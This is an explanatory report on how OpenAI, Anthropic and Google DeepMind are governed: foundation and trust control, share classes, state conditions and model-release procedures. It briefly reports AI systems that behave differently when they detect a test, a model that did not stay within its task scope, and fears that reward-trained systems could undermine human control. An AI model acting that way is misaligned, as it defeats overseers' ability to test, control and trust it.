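At closing the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and investors and current and former employees held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported holdings of $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

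The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, that only it holds, so its control does not depend on this stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent and still choose the board. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups that wants securities regulators to make OpenAI explain this arrangement to investors before it goes public. Selling the stake might make the Foundation a better overseer, since a delayed product would cost it less money.

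Only the Foundation can appoint commercial directors, but other shareholders can also remove them. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the shareholdings of October 2025, with one vote per share, this would have taken about nine-tenths of the votes outside the Foundation, and therefore Microsoft's support. The Foundation would then have filled the empty seats. Investors' removal power is therefore weak, though it would grow if the Foundation sold its shares.

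Dismissing the chief executive may have become harder. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors to approve it, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, a secondary account of testimony by the Columbia law professor David Schizer. There are now eight such directors, so dismissal would need six votes and three directors could block it. If the Foundation's board of eleven decides by simple majority, six of its members could get around a block by replacing enough commercial directors to secure the votes for dismissal. However, most of those six would also have to be commercial directors.

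### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings's review took more than a year and included advice from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The two attorneys general then agreed not to object to the restructuring, on nearly identical conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of those conditions.

The memorandum's most unusual term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. PBC directors normally balance profit against other interests. The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, including whether to halt a release, but the memorandum does not otherwise define "safety and security". A board could plausibly treat a military contract or lobbying against a safety law as outside the rule.

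The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that can vote for directors. It must also give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, though its own board decides who counts as independent. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law only requires PBCs to send shareholders a statement every two years.

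The weakest point is that the Foundation can voluntarily give up its control. Its approval rights last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to relinquish them. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any loss of its right to appoint directors. This does not give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the charity.

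The memorandum states that Bonta also relied on what OpenAI told him, and a lawyer for the operating company signed on the charity's behalf. The first condition on the list is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. A state official could reasonably want this, but it doesn't benefit the rest of humanity, and it suggests that California, like Pennsylvania in the Hershey case, has local reasons to care about the company.

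The attorneys general could impose these terms only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They would have had no comparable power over a rival that had always been an ordinary company. Fan and Nguyen propose closing that gap by amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

### Who can enforce them

Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and their disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both attorneys general can also rely on general charity law. Not For Private Gain argues that this law would let them intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove commercial directors who were undermining the mission. California's office has told Bracy's coalition that it is investigating OpenAI, and in September 2026 it announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Neither attorney general is known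 to have taken OpenAI to court over the conditions.

The commercial company's shareholders have only the narrow right to sue over how a PBC's directors balance its interests. While the company is private, they need a 2 per cent stake to sue, which was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. After a stock market listing, the threshold would fall to $2 million of shares, which a small charity or a few wealthy employees could afford. They would still have to overcome the law's deference to directors. Large investors could sue already, but they have little reason to demand a slower release.

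In *Musk v. OpenAI* (formally *Musk v. Altman*), Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth $800 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the two sides disagreed about when Musk should have known of the alleged breach. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk to Microsoft's investment in 2023. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against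 Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The verdict therefore settled very little about enforcing a charitable mission. No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders violated their duties to the charity. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim. Bonta has agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, however, as long as the information OpenAI provided was accurate. The case did force executives and directors to testify under oath, which no regulator had made them do in public. Few donors can afford to bring a lawsuit like this one, which went to a three-week trial, and the donor who did owns a competing AI company, as OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly pointed out.

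### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power to dismiss commercial directors is a check only if its own directors would use it. Eleven people sit on the Foundation's board, and nine of them, including Altman, are also directors of the commercial company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano. In July 2026 the Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, and put them on both boards.

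OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. A separate charity board would know only what the company chose to tell it, whereas directors on both boards see the business from the inside. But these directors owe duties to both the mission and a company with shareholders, and the Foundation would have to rely on them to overrule decisions they had made as company directors. Aprill said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is annual training on both sets of duties, given by outside counsel and the company's own compliance officer.

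The attorneys general had also required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition seven weeks early. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote. He has kept his government post, but the OpenAI Foundation said that he would recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise.

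Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these numbers are personal beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He fears that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, and that training them to maximise reward could lead them to undermine human control. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

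Outsiders cannot verify much about whether OpenAI is meeting the conditions set by the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of those conditions in September, just before Christiano's appointment. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The Foundation had no chief executive and no known staff for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

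Critics were harsher on the restructuring's first anniversary. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It cited a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. It also put Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Such interests make it harder to rely on the board's own judgment of who is independent, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly. The *OpenAI Report Card* also accused OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission. That charge is weaker, because it concerns the wording of a mission statement, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring.

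### Evidence from older foundation-owned companies

Denmark has the best evidence on whether charities make good owners. Foundations there control some of the country's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, carried less debt and replaced their managers less often than companies with other kinds of owners. A widely quoted estimate from this line of research is that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies.

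This stability does not seem to come with poor results. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other companies listed there on share returns, accounting profits and market value. This is surprising because economists would expect managers without a profit-seeking owner to become complacent.

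The companies being compared also differ in other ways. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation once it has succeeded, so part of the gap in survival probably existed before the foundation took over. Low turnover among managers may reflect patience, or it may mean that nobody is strong enough to remove a bad chief executive.

Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act when it wants to. In 2025, the company replaced its chief executive after it lost ground in the market for obesity drugs and its share price fell. Later that year, seven directors, including the chair, left after a dispute with the foundation over how much of the board to renew, and the foundation's chair took over as company chair. The company kept running, without a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. But the foundation stepped in to restore commercial performance, whereas OpenAI's Foundation exists to step in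 when safety requires giving up some of that performance.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies over several years and found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. The link may not be causal, since a foundation could become more involved because its company is struggling. Still, Danish governance guidelines advise against having most of a foundation's directors sit on the board of the company it controls, unless that company is a wholly owned holding company. At OpenAI, nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, far more than the guidelines recommend.

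OpenAI differs from all these companies because its mission could require it to stand aside, which limits what their record can show about it. A Danish foundation's charter often makes the company's survival one of its purposes, so a brewery that lasts a century has done what its founder wanted. OpenAI's published charter, by contrast, promises that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind the commercial company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

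## A trust, founders and shareholders: who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides the power to choose its directors, whereas one charity appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders have enough votes to elect the other three, although they own only about a tenth of the stock. This arrangement took full effect when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. The main public account of it is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and the final prospectus that followed.

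### Five classes of stock

In most companies a share carries both a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic has separated the two.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
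| T | The LTBT (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the total votes in it. If Class A holders have 1 billion votes, the Class F share has about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 2.008 billion. New stock therefore cannot dilute the founders' voting power in the general vote, and the Class A holders would lose to them even if they all voted together.

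Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' total share of the vote is above 50.1 per cent, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. On Lichtenberg's share counts, this would reduce their combined holding from about 10 per cent of the company to about 2 per cent, but would not change the Class F vote. A founder could give away up to 98 per cent and still have a say in the Class F vote.

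*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives prospectus figures showing that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Both hold Class N stock, so shares worth more than a quarter of the company carry no general vote. The two partners instead have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that none of this shows a supplier using its contract to press the company. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. This makes little difference while the founders have their majority, but could matter a good deal once they lose it.

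### Who elects the seven directors

The listing changed who fills one of the seats. The names and the pre-listing column below come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the charter Anthropic adopted in September.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | LTBT | LTBT, with an additional approval for one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
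| 2 | Common shareholders | General vote, which the founders control | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders (outside investors) | General vote, which the founders control | Yasmin Razavi |

Outside investors thus lost the one seat they could fill on their own. The founders gained control of that seat, as well as the Class F share. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the purpose of granting them was to insulate the leaders from shareholder pressure.

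*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explains that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026, but its appointees outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks that spring. That period began in April, when Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, joined the board, and ended in May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. The trust had not replaced Kreps by early October.

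An empty seat can change who decides a vote. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. With three trust directors and three others on the board, Dario Amodei would have decided any question that split the two groups. Zinner mentions that one of the trust's seats requires an additional approval, which carries a similar risk because whoever holds it could keep the seat empty by rejecting candidates. A deadline for filling vacancies would help with the tie-breaking problem, and a neutral approver would help with the risk of blocked candidates.

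### How the trust chooses its members

The LTBT has five places, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Shareholders have no part in appointments or renewals. If trustees lose confidence in a colleague, the simplest option is to let that person's term expire, which takes at most a year. With four trustees in office, three votes make a majority, so three people can decide who joins the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

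The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling holder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block a candidate, but it gives a founder time to argue against one before the trustees have committed themselves.

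Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, which leaves them the choice of directors and the right to give advice. A Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described a trust that could also block important decisions. The two accounts may be compatible. The September charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and loops presumes that this was meant to let the trust act through its directors. If so, the trust can block a decision only through the board, and only if the directors agree with the trustees.

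### Who can overrule or dissolve the trust

Commentators disagree about who controls Anthropic. loops found nothing in the charter that would let shareholders override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. loops read the charter of a private company three weeks before the registration statement appeared, while Mowshowitz read about the structure that would apply after the listing, with two new classes of stock, F and E.

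So the founders cannot overrule the trust without the employees' support. It is less clear how large the employee vote must be. Anthropic's cover page describes Class E's vote only as covering "certain limited matters", and Mowshowitz's list of conclusions does not include a threshold. Even a four-fifths requirement might not protect the trust much in a crisis, since more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023. An employee vote is a check on founders whom the staff distrust. But if the trust had just delayed a product and popular founders opposed the delay, employees could easily help them overrule the trust.

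Both Anthropic's charter and the trust's own agreement matter here. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the board and the founders could not amend the charter to remove the trust's power to elect directors without the trust's consent. The September charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops infers that any way of dismantling the trust against its will must be in the trust's agreement. That fits Anthropic's 2023 announcement that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe because the trust was an experiment. The present role for employees looks like a successor to that rule, though the two may differ in detail.

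Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who does not support the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is fairly weak, because a PBC's directors have wide discretion and few people can sue them.

### What happens as the founders leave

A majority of the remaining founders, or four people while all seven remain, decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, so the Class A holders decide the matter. For example, if the Class A holders split 60–40, the overall vote is also 60–40.

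The Class F share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With three left, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, so the last stage of founder control could quite possibly be control by one family.

After the share expires, Class A holders elect the three directors, and the trust still elects its four because Class T has no expiry date. The board then divides into three groups with three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer could not win a majority of the board anyway while the trust is in place, so staggered terms would mostly slow down shareholders who wanted to replace the other three directors. Staggered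 terms would become a serious takeover defence only if the trust no longer existed.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Formally, this is right, so the choice of trustees today matters most for a period when the people who designed the system may all have left.

### A disagreement over releasing a model

Suppose tests show that a new model is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. All four of the trust's directors want to delay its release for three months while staff improve the safeguards. The founders think the safeguards are good enough and want to release it now.

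Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a release, so the founders prevail unless the board intervenes. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Without one, the directors could hear of a problem too late, or from executives who have already made up their minds. A problem is most likely to surface early in the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members in October, Narasimhan and former White House official Liddell, were both trust appointees.

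If the question reaches the full board, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. Officers answer to the board under Delaware law, so an order to delay would bind Dario Amodei regardless of the company's policy. But the founders would win if one trust director changed sides. If the trust's fourth seat were empty, the vote would be three to three, and Amodei could break the tie if the listed company has kept the September rule.

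The founders could then turn to the shareholders, where they win every general vote, but this would not help them much. They cannot dismiss the trust's directors without cause, and a disagreement about safeguards is hardly cause. They could pass a resolution in favour of release, but it would normally be only advisory. They cannot amend the charter because the board must first propose the amendment, and it has just voted four to three against them.

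If Amodei refused to carry out the order, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, though he would keep his board seat for as long as the founders chose to elect him. The situation would then resemble OpenAI's in 2023, and the trust's directors would have to consider whether the staff would stay. They would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's directors in one respect, because Anthropic's founders would still control three board seats and half the general vote when a successor took over, whereas Altman had no vote at OpenAI after his dismissal.

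The trustees would also face pressure, because they can remove the directors they elected. If three of the four trustees came to agree with the founders, they could replace the board's majority and the delay would end. Trustees who supported the delay could also use this power to replace a director who wavered.

The founders' last resort is the override, in which they would ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. If they won, they would get their release and also weaken or end the trust. Organising a vote at a listed company usually takes weeks, so the trust's side has a strong legal position for a short delay. That position weakens as the delay goes on and staff come to resent it.

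If the founders wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted to release a model, the founders would have a considerable advantage, because they manage the people who would have to release it. The structure makes it easier for either side to hold a model back than to release one, which is probably right for a company worried about irreversible harm.

### The case for the structure

Most of the argument for Anthropic's design concerns shareholders. A director whom the trust elects need not worry about investors' votes, and could let the share price fall for the sake of safety. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026) accepts this part of the company's case. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth that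 refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him unfit to run the platform. Anthropic's directors could lawfully refuse such an offer, and with the founders and the trust in place nobody could buy enough shares to replace them.

Money also protects the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private stock sale, while $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year from the end of September 2026. A company with that much money can survive a few months without a new product. This protection is temporary, because Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a longer period. Oddly, Anthropic raised the money by taking on the public shareholders from whom the structure is supposed to protect it.

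Anthropic's founders offer their own conduct as evidence. In their letter to investors, they recall holding back the company's most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, at a substantial cost in revenue. They deserve some credit for this, and it is some evidence of their intentions. But the delay happened before the listing and the founders agreed with it, so it doesn't show what the trust could do against them.

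I think the division of power would be a better argument than any of these if both halves were equally strong.

The founders know the technology and run the company. The trust gains nothing from a model release and can outvote them on the board. Neither can easily abandon the mission for profit without the other's agreement, though how well this protects the mission depends on the trustees.

### Doubts about the trustees

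The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission but also raises the question of how independent the trustees are. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The founders' direct influence has presumably faded as trustees have left, although trustees who choose their own successors tend to choose like-minded people.

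A more recent departure is more troubling. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and this does less to keep them independent if they can expect a senior job there afterwards. A rule that former trustees must wait two or three years before working for Anthropic would be a small burden on the company.

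Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Now that Cuéllar has left, its members are Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. All are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees do not evaluate models themselves, so they do not all need to be AI safety specialists. But they do have to recognise which prospective directors would ask the right questions about a dangerous model. One specialist among the five trustees would make that easier, and the vacant seat is an obvious opportunity to appoint one.

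Specialists would not ensure that directors get the information they need. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every use, and that it could lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Directors who are well protected from shareholders can still approve a bad release if nobody tells them what is wrong with the model.

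Secrecy makes all this harder to assess. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Bilanz also described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before the registration statement appeared. The prospectus has since explained how trustees take office, but its summary is a poor basis for judging who can change the agreements.

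The protection from shareholders also makes it harder for them to restrain the company. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. That applies as much to a pension fund that thinks the company is reckless as to a hedge fund that wants faster growth.

### Founder control at other companies

Founder control is common among the companies that build frontier models, but outside Anthropic there is usually no trust alongside it. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta but has about 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each, and he can elect the whole board. Elon Musk had about 42 per cent of SpaceX's equity and 79 per cent of its votes while it was private, and he kept control when the company, which by then owned the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. A director of either company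 who wanted to delay a model against the founder's wishes could lose the seat at the next election. At Anthropic no single founder can replace a director in this way, and the seven founders together can do so for only three seats.

Alphabet has three classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none, much like Anthropic's Class N. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B and have just over half the votes between them. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Its safety decisions therefore depend on Alphabet's management and ultimately on Page and Brin, who no longer have executive jobs there.

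Research on ordinary companies is mixed on whether investors do worse when insiders' votes exceed their ownership. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that US companies with two classes of stock were worth more when insiders owned more of the company, and less when insiders had more of the votes. But data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, show that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Selection may explain part of this, because founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on extra votes. Neither result measures safety. A founder who has given away most of a fortune may even be a better guardian of safety, because they have less to gain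 from an early release.

The closest parallel to the LTBT is the trust through which the Ochs-Sulzberger family controls the New York Times. It holds nearly all of the newspaper's Class B stock, which elects about 70 per cent of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. The trust exists to protect the paper's independence. In 2007, after a campaign by a Morgan Stanley fund, holders of 42 per cent of the public shares withheld their votes from directors. The family kept the structure, and the fund sold its stake.

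The family trust at the Times is encouraging evidence that a trust can hold off impatient investors for a long time. It is weaker evidence that a trust can restrain the people who run the company, because the family supplies both the trustees and the publisher. Anthropic's trustees have no inheritance or family name tied to the company, so they have less reason than the family to favour profit, but also less reason to watch the company closely.

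## How a company decides to train, use or release a model

Directors and trustees choose who runs an AI company, but they rarely decide what happens to a particular model. Executives and staff make those decisions under a safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Most of a framework covers tests and safeguards. The part about who decides is short, and in OpenAI's framework it takes up little more than one of 21 pages.

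### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

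Suppose a new OpenAI model may be dangerously good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer look, for instance by experts who try to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards block each route, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, more testing or stricter conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

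The SAG has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leaders can also decide without the SAG, since the framework expressly denies it the power to "filibuster". But any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. This gives the SAG some influence, because a chief executive who overrode a clear warning would have to expect colleagues to find out.

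OpenAI recently applied this procedure to its Astra models. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and it paused internal work on the model until the company could meet stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Later that month it decided not to release a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

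OpenAI's procedure can therefore lead to a refusal even when the company has strong commercial reasons to sell the product. But the refusal, like the training pauses, was OpenAI's own choice.

Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. The update was not ready when Astra came close to that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under new security requirements. Whether that counts as a halt depends on whether those requirements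 were the safeguards OpenAI had said it would specify, and under the framework OpenAI's own executives decide that.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can require safety changes and halt a release. Under the Foundation's agreement with California's attorney general, it can do so even when a model meets the company's own thresholds, as Stokel-Walker notes. The committee can therefore decide that the rules are too weak, as well as check whether management followed them. The 2025 framework describes a smaller role, in which the committee reviews decisions and asks for reports, and leaves any overruling to the board.

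Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left that September, when the company made it independent of management. The remaining members were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired it; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If the other four still serve, three of the five members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the commercial company's board.

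The SSC is not publicly known to have halted a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They consider the number of stops a poor measure of control and prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. A committee that management takes seriously might never need to issue a formal order. OpenAI could publish the number of changed decisions each year without revealing anything about its models, which would help outsiders judge whether management respects the committee or the committee is idle.

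The SSC also depends on others to alert it to possible problems. It can demand information from executives, but its members have other jobs and can only ask about problems they have heard of.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind give less detail about who could overrule management. The table below draws mainly on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares 12 companies' frameworks.

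| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts, with no standing committee | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who else is told | SSC | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Government authorities in some cases |
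| Who can overrule | SSC and the board | The board, under ordinary company law | Alphabet's management and board, under ordinary company law |

Anthropic's entries for who advises and who is told come from its 2025 policy. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared their decision, the report on safeguards, and any feedback with the board and the trust before a release. The trustees could therefore learn of a dispute in time to raise it with the directors they had elected. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If he still holds the post, both people who decide on a release are founders.

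Outsiders cannot tell who makes these decisions at Google DeepMind. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google may well have a clear internal rule, but outsiders cannot check whether the right people followed it.

### Commitments that companies have weakened

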